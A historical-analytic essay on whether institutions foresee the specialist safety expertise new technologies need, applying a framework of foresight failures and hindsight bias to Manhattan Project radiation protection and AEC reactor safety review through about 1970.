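# Do institutions foresee the safety expertise a new technology will need? Nuclear power, biology, computing and AI

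## What it means to foresee a need for expertise

A new technology usually creates safety work before anyone has trained to do it. The first power reactors needed engineers who could judge someone else's reactor design. Experiments that moved genes between organisms needed people who could say which ones were safe to run and what containment they required. AI developers and governments now look for people who can test whether a model is dangerous. A common view is that governments and other institutions predictably fail to see such needs in time, so experts become available only after an accident. Historical evidence can support or undermine this view.

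"Expertise" is too loose a word for the test, because a university may employ a specialist in radiation protection while the agency that licenses reactors has nobody to read the applications. The test instead uses specialist capacity, which means trained people in posts, with the budget, tools and authority to do a defined safety job at the required volume. Recognition means a dated, documented statement that somebody will need a particular kind of expertise. The statement may come from an individual, a specialist body or the responsible institution, and the source matters a good deal.

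### Four failures and the opposite error

When critics complain that an institution failed to foresee a need for experts, they may mean any of four things:

- Nobody sees the need.
- Specialists see it, but the responsible institution does not.
- The institution sees it but does not build the capacity.
- The institution builds the capacity and then loses it.

These failures look alike from outside because the experts are missing when they are needed, but they require very different remedies. A forecasting office might help where nobody sees the need, but it would not help an agency that has already been warned and has declined to fund the expertise. Strictly speaking, foresight fails only when the institution that has to act does not see the need, whether or not anyone else does. If most of the historical trouble turns out to lie in building and keeping capacity, the common view is wrong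 about the cause, even where it is right that experts were missing.

The opposite error is the over-forecast, a predicted need for specialists that never arrives, arrives much later, or is much smaller than predicted. Over-forecasts waste money, leave specialists without work, and make the next warning easier to dismiss. They also seldom make the news, and anyone who remembers only the warnings that came true will overrate warnings in general. Whether an official was prudent to ignore a warning depends partly on how many similar warnings came to nothing.

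### When capacity is in time

Capacity is in time only if

recognition date + decision delay + training time ≤ date of need,

where training time includes recruitment. The decision delay and the training time together make up the lead time.

In a hypothetical case, an engineer at a safety agency writes a memo in 1960 predicting that companies will start applying for licences for a new kind of plant in 1966, and that the agency will need thirty reviewers it does not have. The agency and the legislature argue for three years before they fund the posts, and hiring and training take another four. The reviewers are ready in 1967, a year late, even though the memo was correct in every detail and came six years ahead.

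Working backwards from the date of the need is more useful to anyone who has to decide. If training takes four years and the experts are needed in 1966, the agency needs to decide by 1962. It looks responsible when it approves thirty posts in 1963, but it has already missed that deadline.

The formula simplifies real cases a little. Training takes less time if an agency can borrow people from a neighbouring field. A regulator with the power to delay licences can postpone the date of need, though applicants then have to wait. A rush of applications can bring the date forward or raise the number of reviewers needed from thirty to ninety. The people deciding in 1960 also have only a forecast of the date of need. They can reasonably wait for better evidence until 1962, but the decisive evidence may well not come until the first batch of applications or the first accident.

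### What "predictable" has to mean

Almost any failure can look predictable once it has happened. The claim is worth testing only if "predictable" means that an outsider could have named the failure beforehand, with the information then available, and that failure is more common than success among comparable cases. This requires predicting the failure itself, whereas the engineer in the invented example predicted only a need. To predict the failure, someone would have had to write in 1960 that the agency would delay until 1963.

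A single good guess does not meet this standard, because many people guess and some will be right by chance. A high failure rate does not meet it either if people only later noticed the feature that makes the cases comparable.

A list of disasters cannot show how often institutions build the right capacity in time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 hazardous technologies have appeared and that institutions built the right capacity in time for 70 of them. Disasters occur in 10 of the 30 cases where capacity came late and in 2 of the 70 where it came in time. Someone who studies only the 12 disasters finds late capacity in 10 of them, or 83 percent, and concludes that institutions nearly always fail, when in fact they succeeded 70 percent of the time. This mistake is easy to make because accidents lead to inquiries, which produce extensive records, while an agency that hired the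 right people in time leaves only a few budget lines.

Political scientists call this selecting on the dependent variable: choosing cases because they had the outcome one wants to explain. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes (1990) retested the arguments of three highly regarded studies in comparative politics on cases chosen without regard to outcome, and the conclusions of all three changed. How much the problem damages a study depends on its frame of comparison, which is the set of cases the conclusion is about. Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, trace some of the disagreement among methodologists to confusion over that frame. The frame here is new technologies with a serious hazard and an institution responsible for it, so it includes early successes and over-forecasts as well as disasters. A few hand-picked cases from that set can show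 whether success ever happens and what the successes had that the failures lacked, but they cannot give a failure rate.

### Judging foresight after the fact

The other half of the definition is that an outsider could have named the failure beforehand. Hindsight bias makes this hard to judge, because people who know an outcome tend to overrate how foreseeable it was. The classic evidence is three experiments that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975 and a health-care safety journal reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003).

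In the first experiment, students at two Israeli universities read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a sentence giving the "true" outcome, which was different for each group, so three of the four sentences were false. The average probability given to a British victory was 33.8 percent among students who read only the account and 57.2 percent among those told that the British had won. Being told that the Gurkhas had won raised the average for that outcome from 21.3 to 38.4 percent. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events, and students gave the reported outcome a higher average probability in every one, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

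Knowing the outcome also changed which facts people thought were important. According to one line in the account, British officers learned caution "only after sharp reverses". In one group of students, those who believed the British had won rated the line's relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11. Any history of warnings has the same problem, because readers notice the memo that proved right and forget the many others.

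In the second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. They could not, and their answers were still distorted by an average of 9.2 points. In the third, 94 students guessed how other students who did not know the outcome had answered. Those who knew an outcome put its probability 8.7 points higher than those who did not. Anyone who looks back and asks what an official should have foreseen is in roughly the same position as the students who knew the outcome. Hindsight also distorts people's memory of their own forecasts. Just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various events, and later asked them to recall their estimates. For events they believed had happened, people remembered giving higher estimates than they had.

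The size of the bias is unsettled. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) pooled 122 studies and found a small overall effect, a correlation of 0.17, or a gap of about a third of a standard deviation between people who know the outcome and people who do not. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen and colleagues, 2021) repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and confirmed its result. The replication record in FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* gives the average effect in that study as 0.60 standard deviations. But *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) ran the same experiment on 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with an effect of only 0.12 when all comparisons were pooled. FORRT lists one more failed replication, but its quoted result matches the Brazilian one so closely that the two may be a single study.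 The bias is therefore probably real, and perhaps modest when the event is remote and the reader has no stake in it. It is also not always an error to judge an event more likely after learning that it happened. Fischhoff points out that someone who has already seen several near-identical wars may properly learn something from the result of the next.

A need should count as foreseen only if a document from before the event states it. This rule guards against overstating foresight in hindsight, and also against officials who deny it to protect their reputations. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, Louisiana's governor maintained that nobody had expected or predicted such levee failures. Irons (2006), in *Hurricane Katrina as a Predictable Surprise*, cites a December 2001 newspaper story reporting that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) ranked hurricane damage to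 New Orleans among the three most likely and most catastrophic disasters facing the country. He also argues that the Army Corps of Engineers, which built the levees, had known since the early 1980s that they might breach.

### Predictable surprises

The term in Irons's title comes from the management writers Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins, whose book *Predictable Surprises* appeared in 2004. Bazerman's *Climate Change as a Predictable Surprise* (2006) defines a predictable surprise as an event that catches an organisation off guard even though its leaders had all the information they needed to anticipate it and its consequences. The details may remain uncertain. Bazerman grants that nobody knew terrorists would fly airliners at New York and Washington in September 2001. But the US government did know that hijackers had tried in 1994 to fly a passenger jet into the Eiffel Tower, and official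 reports had described the lax screening at American airports.

Irons condenses the book's criteria to four. First, leaders know that a problem exists and will not solve itself. Second, members of the organisation realise that it is getting worse. Third, fixing it costs a lot now and brings no immediate benefit. Fourth, people keep to a status quo that works, while a minority opposes change to protect its own interests. Hiring safety specialists fits the third criterion rather well, because their salaries start at once and they succeed when accidents do not happen. Bazerman adds a psychological explanation, that people discount the future too heavily and dislike paying to prevent a harm they have never experienced.

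These criteria clearly describe one of the four failures, in which an institution sees a need for expertise and does not build it. They exclude the failure in which nobody sees the need. When specialists see it and the institution does not, the answer depends on what counts as leaders' awareness. An unread report in the agency's own files might qualify, but a warning in an outside journal probably would not. The loss of existing capacity fits if leaders know it is happening. Irons describes an example from the Katrina case. Staff left FEMA as the new Department of Homeland Security absorbed it, and in a survey 80 percent of FEMA's employees said the move had weakened the agency.

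The scheme is less useful as evidence of how often institutions fail. Bazerman and Watkins built it on the September 11 attacks and the collapse of the energy company Enron, which they chose because both had ended badly. It leaves out problems that leaders knew about and declined to spend money on, but that came to very little. Bazerman also assumes that a large disaster is almost certainly coming, but people deciding whether to train thirty reviewers for an industry that may never appear are rarely that sure.

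### Five dates

Five dates are enough to place a historical case among the four failures, or to count it as a success:

- the first documented recognition of the need, along with who wrote it and for whom;
- the first specialist post or body;
- the point at which capacity matched the workload;
- the trigger, meaning the event, such as an accident, a law or a surge of applications, after which the institution built the capacity;
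- any later decline.

We can learn most from the order of these events. If the earliest recognition anyone can find comes after the trigger, probably nobody foresaw the need. A long gap between an outsider's warning and the first post suggests that the warning never reached the institution or didn't lead it to act, and the institution's own papers should show which. The gap between the first post and adequate capacity is the easiest to misread, because on an organisation chart even an office of three people looks like enough. It is also the hardest to date, because institutions record when they founded an office but seldom when it became large enough.

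### How a reactor works and what its regulator does

Nuclear power offers one of the longest records of institutions building and losing safety expertise, and understanding it requires some basic physics. In a reactor, a neutron splits the nucleus of a uranium atom. This process, called fission, releases heat and two or three more neutrons, which split other nuclei in a chain reaction. Operators control the rate with materials that absorb neutrons, usually rods that slide in and out of the core. In most power reactors, water flowing past the fuel carries the heat away to make steam, which drives a turbine.

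Pushing the control rods fully in stops the chain reaction within seconds, but the fuel keeps producing heat because the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and release energy as they decay. This heat is about 6 or 7 percent of full power just after shutdown and roughly half a percent a day later. In a large reactor producing 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power, half a percent is 15 megawatts, enough to boil away more than 20 tonnes of water an hour. Unless something keeps replacing or cooling that water, the fuel overheats, its metal cladding reacts with steam to produce hydrogen, and eventually the core melts. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 happened after the reactor had shut itself down.

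Much of reactor safety therefore consists of keeping the core cool, which requires pumps, back-up pumps, and a back-up supply of electricity or steam to drive them. The fuel pellets, the cladding, and the steel vessel and pipes around the core each hold radioactive material in. In most designs, the last physical barrier is the containment, a thick steel or concrete building around all of these, built to keep in whatever escapes from them.

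The company that runs the plant designs or buys these defences and bears the first responsibility for them. A safety regulator checks its work. The regulator writes the requirements, reviews the company's analysis of what could go wrong, and grants or refuses a licence, often with conditions. Its inspectors visit during construction and operation, and it can fine the company or order a shutdown. It also collects reports of faults from every plant it oversees and changes the rules when a pattern emerges. Most of this work requires technical expertise. A reviewer who cannot redo the company's calculation of how fast a core heats up after a pipe breaks has to take the company's word for it. A full review also needs people who can check its calculations about metals, instruments, earthquakes and how operators behave in the control room.

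## Radiation protection in the Manhattan Project

The first people whose job was to protect others from a reactor's radiation started work months before any reactor ran. They belonged to the Metallurgical Laboratory, the cover name for a University of Chicago group that was trying to start a chain reaction in uranium as a step towards an atomic bomb. Its director, the physicist Arthur Compton, set up a Health Division in the summer of 1942. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Effects of Radiation* (2014), the laboratory had begun work on radiation's effects that spring, nearly six months before the US government formally approved the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb.

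### Injuries from X-rays and radium

Compton's physicists could draw on more than forty years of experience with radiation injuries. Doctors took up X-rays almost as soon as Wilhelm Röntgen discovered them in 1895, and the harm soon became apparent, but their professional societies reacted slowly. *The Origins of the Health Physics Society* (Kathren and Tarr, 1974) traces the first organised effort to April 1899, when a British society set up a committee to collect evidence. Conflicting data and a stubborn belief that X-rays were harmless hampered the committee, and British radiologists did not adopt a resolution calling for strict protective rules until 1915. The first numerical limit came in 1924, when the physicist Arthur Mutscheller set the permissible monthly exposure at a hundredth of the amount that reddens the skin, according to the museum's *Health Physics & Nuclear Medicine Before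 the Manhattan Project* (2017).

The harm from radium was harder to notice. Workers, most of them young women, painted watch and instrument dials with a glowing mixture of radium and zinc sulphide, and many used their lips to shape their brushes to a point. A small fraction of the radium they swallowed settled in their bones and stayed there almost indefinitely. A painter could take in a little every day for years before her bones decayed or she developed anaemia or bone cancer, and many painters died.

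By 1941 American specialists knew how to prevent radium injuries among dial painters. They set out the method in a National Bureau of Standards handbook, *Safe Handling of Radioactive Luminous Compound* (1941), issued because military orders for luminous markings were bringing many new workers into the trade. Employers were to take workers off dial painting if a breath test showed more than 0.1 microgram of radium in the body. Badly injured painters had carried between 12 and 100 micrograms. The handbook also limited whole-body exposure to gamma rays, which are as penetrating as X-rays, to 0.1 roentgen (a unit based on how strongly the rays ionise air) per working day. The Bureau credited such precautions for the lack of newly reported injuries in recent years.

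Compton recalled that the push for a health programme came from the physicists. They knew about the early experimenters with radioactive materials, and in his words, "Not many of them had lived very long." The physicists expected to handle materials millions of times more active. Compton's recollection is weak evidence of foresight, since he knew how the project had turned out. But the Bureau published its handbook, and Compton founded the Health Division, before the first reactor ran. The physicists' fear also helps to explain why he acted so quickly. Unlike the early dial painters, who ran a comparable risk without knowing it, the physicists saw the hazard they would face, and they worked for a man who could hire specialists to deal with it.

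### Eight health physicists

Compton hired Robert Stone, a prominent radiologist from the University of California, to run the division. He gave the division two equal aims, to protect the project's workers and to protect the public from the project's operations. Within the division, the physicist Ernest Wollan led a section of eight people who worked full time on radiation safety. They called themselves health physicists, a name meant to disguise what they did, according to the National Park Service's *Health Physics*.

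Nobody had to train these eight from scratch. Wollan had studied X-ray scattering under Compton and then worked with him on cosmic rays, so he already knew how to measure radiation. Herbert Parker had been working as a medical physicist in Seattle. Neighbouring fields could supply such people, so the training time was close to zero. The decision delay was also short, because Compton had authority over his own laboratory.

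Wollan's first task was to calculate how much shielding the first reactor, Chicago Pile-1, would need. On 2 December 1942, when the pile first sustained a chain reaction, he had an electroscope on the balcony above it to measure gamma rays and a film camera to record the readings. *It Belonged to Wollan* (Health Physics Society Newsletter, 1996) adds that he seems to have spent part of the day outside with a survey instrument, checking his calculations.

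It took longer to find a good way of measuring each worker's dose. Pocket instruments gave unreliable readings, and Wollan had a low opinion of the existing methods for using photographic film, which darkens when radiation strikes it. In September 1942 he and Norm Goldstein began to develop a better method. Their badge held a packet of dental film behind a millimetre of cadmium, which made the film respond more evenly to rays of different energies. They began issuing standardised badges only in late 1943, about a year after the pile first ran. Parker meanwhile worked on new units and developed the rem. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History explains that the rem, unlike the roentgen, expresses a dose by its biological effect.

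Exposure limits were harder to set, because much of the necessary biological research had not been done. The official history by the Manhattan District (1946), the Army organisation that ran the project, records that laboratories and even some plants were already using many of the materials that the District's medical staff had yet to study. The staff knew the hazards of radioactivity "in a general manner" from dial painting. They set limits for the main kinds of radiation, and for the amounts of substances such as plutonium and polonium in the air and in the body. They could not analyse the tissues of living workers, so they measured the amounts excreted in urine and set limits for those too.

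To protect people from plutonium, the Chicago scientists covered the laboratory floors with linoleum, banned eating, and provided masks, gloves and outer clothing. These rules closely resemble the Bureau's rules for dial-painting shops, which also recommended linoleum and banned food. According to the museum's *Safety* (2014), the project's main sites at Los Alamos, Hanford and Oak Ridge had adopted similar procedures by mid-1944. Workers also had their nostrils swabbed, and a swab that gave 100 or more counts a minute on an alpha-particle detector meant the worker had probably inhaled plutonium dust.

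### Limits of the protection

Stone's division was small and depended on the Manhattan District for money and permission to do research. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project, grew frustrated with scientists whose concern about hazards they could not yet define threatened to slow work on the bomb. In the spring of 1943 he decided to create a separate medical section under his own control, with powers that overrode the Chicago division's. He picked Stafford Warren to lead it that April and formally appointed him in November. Warren knew radiation medicine, and had also worked extensively for the Eastman company and understood the demands of industrial production.

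Warren, who had authority over the project's health policy, thought that "normal industrial practices were good enough" for atomic work, and that special standards should wait for proof of prompt, clear-cut biological changes. The standard he adopted would miss the kind of harm that had killed the dial painters. A government handbook had explained two years earlier that a worker could accumulate a dangerous amount of radium with no early symptoms. Warren's staff still reduced exposures.

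The project's safety record looked good by ordinary measures. Between January 1943 and June 1945 it had 62 deaths and 3,879 disabling injuries, about 62 percent below the level in private industry, and the National Safety Council gave it an award. These figures are a poor measure of radiation harm, because a count that ended in 1945 could not include cancers that take years to develop. By 1944 the specialists had so few radiation detectors that Los Alamos started to develop its own, including a 19-pound portable model called "Pee Wee". Because of secrecy, staff on related projects could exchange very little information and sometimes duplicated one another's work.

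Two physicists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, died in experiments on criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself. On 21 August 1945 Harry Daghlian, alone in the room except for a guard, dropped a tungsten carbide brick onto a stack of them around a plutonium core. The bricks reflected neutrons back into the plutonium, and the extra one set off a burst of fission. He died 25 days later. On 21 May 1946 Louis Slotin was lowering a beryllium shell over the same core, using a screwdriver to keep the shell from closing. The screwdriver slipped, and he died nine days later. Both men knew the danger, so fear for one's own life was evidently not enough to prevent accidents. A film badge could only have recorded their doses afterwards. To prevent such deaths, the laboratory needed rules about how near to criticality anyone could bring a core by hand. After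 Slotin's accident it moved these experiments to remote control, and criticality safety later became a specialty.

People who lived near the plants had weaker protection than the workers, although protecting the public was one of Compton's two aims and Parker had set the same goal when he started Hanford's programme in 1944. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that took over the project in 1947, told Congress in its *Quarterly Progress Report* (1950) that production plants necessarily discharged some radioactive waste, and that unjustifiably strict limits would make them too expensive to run. The AEC was still researching how much protection the plants' neighbours needed, and did not yet have routine methods for detecting weak radiation in water, air and food. *A Critical Review of the Department of Energy's Epidemiologic Research* describes numerous releases into the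 air, soil and groundwater around weapons sites over the following decades, some of them deliberate. The government kept the hazard secret from the people living there, so they could not press for protection as Compton's physicists had.

### From a wartime section to a profession

Most of Wollan's group moved to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the project was building a larger reactor. Parker organised the health physics programme there in 1943 before going to Hanford. Oak Ridge began formally training new specialists in radiation protection in 1944, before the war ended. By January 1950 the AEC counted about 375 professional health physicists in its plants and laboratories and in clinical and experimental stations. In 1947 the AEC had given the job of judging whether a reactor's design was safe to a Reactor Safeguard Committee, not to the health physicists.

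The AEC expected to need more radiation protection specialists as atomic energy production and the use of radioactive isotopes grew, but its training programme was small. Thirteen students finished the regular courses in September 1949, and 24 started that October, equal to about 6 percent of the existing workforce. The AEC then moved the programme to the University of Rochester and the Oak Ridge Institute of Nuclear Studies. For 1952–53, according to *Radiological physics* in Physics Today, graduates could apply for fellowships at Rochester or Vanderbilt University. The AEC paid fellows' tuition and $1,500 to $2,500 a year for living expenses, and they spent the last three months at Oak Ridge.

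Many of the trainees wanted to stay in touch after they left for their jobs, and Elda Anderson, who took charge of Oak Ridge's health physics training in 1949, encouraged them to think of themselves as a separate profession. When one of her former students proposed a radiation protection society in the trade magazine *Nucleonics* in 1952, an official of the industrial hygienists' association objected that radiation protection was merely a newly emphasised part of occupational health. In June 1955, attendees at a conference at Ohio State University voted 180 to 15 to found what became the Health Physics Society. It had 628 members a year later and nearly 3,000 by 1966.

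In 1959 the society also established the American Board of Health Physics to certify qualified practitioners. Fifteen candidates sat the first written examination in June 1960, and 13 were certified, although the average score was 58.7 percent. Kathren and Tarr also note that 11 of the 13 members of the society's first permanent board came from the AEC or from projects and laboratories it sponsored. The new profession had its own journal, examination and code of ethics, but most of its leaders depended on the programme whose hazards they measured.

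### The five dates

| | Radiation protection |
|---|---|
| First documented recognition | For radium work, well before 1941, since the Bureau's handbook of that year cites earlier investigations and 15 years of experience with precautions; for reactor work, spring 1942, by Compton and his physicists |
| First specialist body | Summer 1942, the Chicago Health Division, with Wollan's section dating from the same year |
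| Capacity matches workload | Roughly late 1943 to mid-1944 for routine protection of workers; later for criticality experiments and for the public |
| Trigger | The plan to build a reactor, with no accident in the project itself |
| Later decline | None evident by 1966 |

The third date is a judgement. Standardised badges came a year after Chicago Pile-1, but that pile ran at low power, at most a couple of hundred watts. The Oak Ridge reactor, which was thousands of times more powerful, started in November 1943, and the first of Hanford's much larger production reactors started in September 1944. The specialists were therefore ready for the everyday work of measuring and limiting workers' exposure at about the time the large reactors were, though the shortage of detectors at Los Alamos suggests that they were only just ready.

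## Reactor safety review at the US Atomic Energy Commission, 1947 to 1974

The AEC set up the Reactor Safeguard Committee in June 1947 with leading reactor experts who served part time. The physicist Edward Teller chaired it for six years. When the committee began work, the government owned every reactor in the country. Electricity companies started applying to build their own eight years later.

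### Trials on paper

Engineers had usually made new machines safer by building them and correcting what went wrong. Teller held that with reactors "the trials had to be on paper because actual errors could be catastrophic." He wrote that a mistake in making a car might kill between one and ten people, and a mistake in planning an aeroplane's safety devices might kill 150, but a reactor that released its radioactive material in the wrong place could endanger a whole city.

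*Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984) describes the procedure Teller adopted. A reactor's designers first imagined the worst accident it could have and designed safety equipment to guarantee that the accident would not happen. The committee then went through the plan and tried to think of a worse accident that was still plausible. If the members could think of one, they judged the designers' analysis inadequate. For example, if the designers' worst case was a pump that stopped, a member might ask what would happen if the pipe next to it burst. Teller recalled that the discussion usually made everyone cautious enough for the committee to advise the AEC that the reactor would be sufficiently safe.

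The first engineer on the committee objected to this procedure, telling Teller that safeguards should be based on actual experience and that the reactors were too new for anyone to establish any safeguards. He resigned after the first meeting, though he cited the pressure of other duties. His objection had some merit, since the procedure could catch only the accidents that somebody thought of, and the members had very little experience for judging which accidents were likely. But the AEC was going to build reactors anyway, and he had no other way of making them safe.

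By 1951 the AEC had turned Teller's procedure into a written requirement, the hazards summary report. The designers of each new reactor had to list its known hazards and the experiments, calculations and assumptions they used to assess them. They had to estimate how much radioactive material a failure would release and what damage it would do. They also reported on earthquakes, where contaminated water would drain, and how many people lived nearby.

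According to Mazuzan and Walker, this was the first time anyone in a major industry had tried to foresee possible disasters and prevent them. That is a large claim, and the agency that succeeded the AEC as regulator sponsored their history. Teller's account of the procedure is also a later recollection. The 1951 requirement is better evidence of foresight, because the AEC imposed it on its own contractors years before it had any private reactors to license.

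Teller's committee, which some of his friends called the "Committee for Reactor Prevention", had less say in what the AEC did with its advice. The five commissioners who ran the agency did not consult it on how to weigh safety against the rest of their programme, because they believed this decision was theirs alone.

### Two professionals and two secretaries

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to build and run reactors under licence from the AEC. By then the AEC had merged Teller's committee with a panel on reactor sites to form the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. The original committee had met twenty times between 1947 and 1953, or a little over three times a year. The new one, whose members still had other jobs, held seven full meetings between the spring of 1954 and April 1955, each preceded by subcommittee meetings.

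Kenneth Nichols, the AEC's general manager, recommended a full-time staff to share the work, and the commissioners created one in April 1955. Alfonso Tammaro, who had to supervise it, told the commissioners he needed the extra responsibility "like I need a hole in the head". Meanwhile Harold Price, an AEC lawyer, was planning a new division to license private reactors. His plan did not mention the hazards staff, and he expected to need only a few technical people to understand what applicants were talking about and direct them to the right part of the agency.

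The hazards staff soon moved into Price's division anyway. It then consisted of one reactor engineer, one reactor physicist and two secretaries. Within a year it had fourteen professionals and five clerical assistants. Consolidated Edison of New York and Commonwealth Edison of Chicago had already applied to build nuclear plants in 1955, while Price's group was still writing the rules for licensing them.

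The staff could grow this quickly because there were experienced people to hire. Clifford Beck, who became its chief, had worked on the Manhattan Project and then at North Carolina State College, where he developed the programme that awarded the first doctorates in nuclear engineering. C. Rogers McCullough, who had followed Teller as chairman of the safeguards committee, took leave from the chemical company Monsanto to become Price's deputy for hazards evaluation. He kept the chairmanship, so for about a year he was in effect reviewing his own department's work, which made some members of the committee uneasy.

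### Promoter and regulator

The AEC made nuclear weapons, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 also required it to promote commercial nuclear power and to protect the public from its hazards. Members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress, had considered giving promotion and regulation to separate agencies. They decided against it largely because both agencies would have had to recruit from the same small pool of technical staff. They also feared that the two would work at cross-purposes while the technology was still young.

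This was a serious argument in 1954, when few people in the country had expertise like Beck's and McCullough's. But the arrangement put the reviewers under commissioners who wanted the industry to grow. One of them, Willard Libby, warned in 1955 that "unnecessary regulation" might end nuclear power before it got started.

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a group of utilities, applied to build a fast breeder reactor, which produces more fuel than it consumes, within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The safeguards committee told the commissioners that there was not enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without danger to the public (Walker 2000, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-1999*). The commissioners granted the construction permit anyway. In 1957 Congress responded by requiring the committee to review every application and the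 AEC to publish the committee's advice (Walker 1992, *Containing the Atom*).

The reactor did have an accident in October 1966, when pieces of zirconium sheet blocked the flow of coolant to two fuel assemblies. This does little to vindicate the committee, which had complained only of a general lack of information. The accident also shows a limit of reviewing designs on paper. The company had left the zirconium sheets off its construction drawings, so reviewers relying on those drawings could not have considered an accident involving them.

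The regulators also had low standing within the AEC. Walker writes that other offices regarded regulation as a backwater and thought it suited their purposes to keep the regulatory staff isolated, small and overworked. Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, estimated in 1967 that the commissioners spent about a sixth of their time on regulation. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, attribute the agency's loss of public trust over the years to both its competing duties and the precedence it gave to weapons and promotion. In 1970 Seaborg and Price remarked that AEC officials had been saying since 1955 that a separate regulator might be appropriate in five or ten years.

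### The surge in orders

In 1963 General Electric offered to build a complete plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed price of $66 million. It expected to lose money on the deal but hoped to persuade other utilities that nuclear power could compete with coal. Westinghouse copied the offer, and the two companies sold twelve such plants in the next three years, after which orders rose sharply.

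| Year | Reactors ordered | AEC regulatory staff | Time to obtain a construction permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | – | 339, including 32 engineers who reviewed reactor applications | – |
| 1965 | 7 | – | At least a year from the choice of a site |
| 1966 | 20 | Reviewers "swamped", according to their director | – |
| 1967 | 31 | More than twice as many reviewing engineers as in 1964 | Seven months for a perfect, uncontested application |
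| 1968 | 17 | Growth nearly stops | – |
| 1970 | – | About 50 percent larger than in 1965 | More than 18 months of AEC review, on average |
| 1971 | – | 540 | – |

The 1965 figure in the last column includes the utility's own preparation, while the 1970 figure counts only the AEC's review, so the real slowdown was probably worse than it looks. It had other causes besides a shortage of reviewers. Utilities sent in incomplete applications, and Peter Morris, who ran reactor licensing, said that his staff had never received a perfect application. More applications also ended in contested hearings.

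The plants were also getting bigger. Utilities were ordering reactors of 800 to 1,100 megawatts when the industry had run only reactors of about 200 megawatts or less. Reviewers therefore had to judge designs that manufacturers had scaled up from much smaller reactors.

Neither the industry nor the AEC had expected so many orders. In 1967 the AEC forecast 80,000 to 110,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 1980, more than double its 1962 forecast for that year. It had known since 1947 what kind of expertise it would need, but it badly underestimated how much. It then overestimated future growth, predicting that nuclear plants would supply half the country's electricity by 2000, but they supplied about a fifth. A planner who relied on that forecast would have trained far too many reviewers.

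The AEC could see the staff shortage of the late 1960s from the applications it had already received, without predicting the distant future. Walker reports that between 1965 and 1970 the regulatory staff grew by about 50 percent while its licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600 percent, so each person had nearly five times as much work. The AEC asked for more staff, and in 1969 Seaborg appealed personally to President Nixon. But the Johnson and Nixon administrations were cutting spending and had put ceilings on hiring, and the appeals achieved very little.

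Because no company could build a reactor without a permit, the shortage of expertise led largely to delays. The AEC could postpone permits, but utilities were planning to meet rising demand for electricity and pressed it hard to move faster. In 1965 an outside panel, most of whose members worked for or advised nuclear companies, urged the AEC to cut the time for a permit to about six months. In 1968 Congressman Craig Hosmer suggested half-jokingly to an industry audience that the government should abolish the safeguards committee, and was surprised to receive a standing ovation.

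The AEC also saved time by postponing some questions. The 1954 Act had divided licensing into two steps, a construction permit and then an operating licence. To get the permit, a company only had to give "reasonable assurance" that it could build and run the plant safely, and it could settle the remaining technical questions during construction. This was sensible for a new industry whose designs were still changing, but each permit also set a rough deadline, several years away, by which someone would need to answer those questions.

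### Emergency core cooling

The most important unanswered question was what would happen if a large pipe broke and the cooling water escaped. The fuel would still be producing heat, so manufacturers fitted emergency core cooling systems to spray or flood the core with fresh water before it melted. Until the mid-1960s the AEC had counted on the containment building to hold in the radioactive material even if these systems failed. By autumn 1966 its regulators and the safeguards committee had realised that the molten core of a large reactor might break through the containment. Public safety therefore depended on emergency cooling systems that nobody had tested in a real accident.

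In October 1966, after the safeguards committee drafted a warning letter, the AEC appointed a task force under William Ergen of Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Six of the other members came from industry, and five from laboratories and institutes that the AEC funded. In its report, published a year later, the task force acknowledged that a melted core might breach the containment, but expressed confidence in the existing cooling systems. Privately, Ergen and a minority of the members thought many of the report's conclusions were judgments rather than solid fact. The AEC's regulatory staff considered the task force too optimistic and told the safeguards committee that the test data were inadequate.

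To get better data, the AEC was building LOFT (short for "loss-of-fluid test"), a small reactor at a test site in Idaho. Researchers would deliberately break a pipe in it and see whether the emergency system cooled the core. In 1967 the contractor, Phillips Petroleum, planned to run the tests with nuclear fuel from May 1971 to September 1972. By early 1970 the AEC did not expect them to begin until late 1974. Phillips had managed the project badly, and money was short. The AEC had also forced a redesign by changing the project's purpose, and it insisted on strict quality standards for the reactor.

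The regulators could not do much about the delays, because another part of the agency ran the research. Milton Shaw, who headed reactor development, had to divide a tight budget between existing reactor types and the breeder, which the commissioners and the Joint Committee wanted most. Spending on safety research for the water-cooled reactors that utilities were buying fell from more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971. The government's budget office made things harder by asking why the AEC needed more safety research if it was already licensing reactors as safe.

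In some of the preliminary tests, in November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho drained the water from a model reactor through a break and injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure kept the coolant away from the core, and about 90 percent of it ran out through the same break. The model was crude. Its electrically heated core was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, and the model had one cooling loop, while real plants had two to four. Nobody had predicted the result, so the tests cast doubt on the calculations that manufacturers and regulators were using for real plants, although they did not show that emergency cooling would fail in one.

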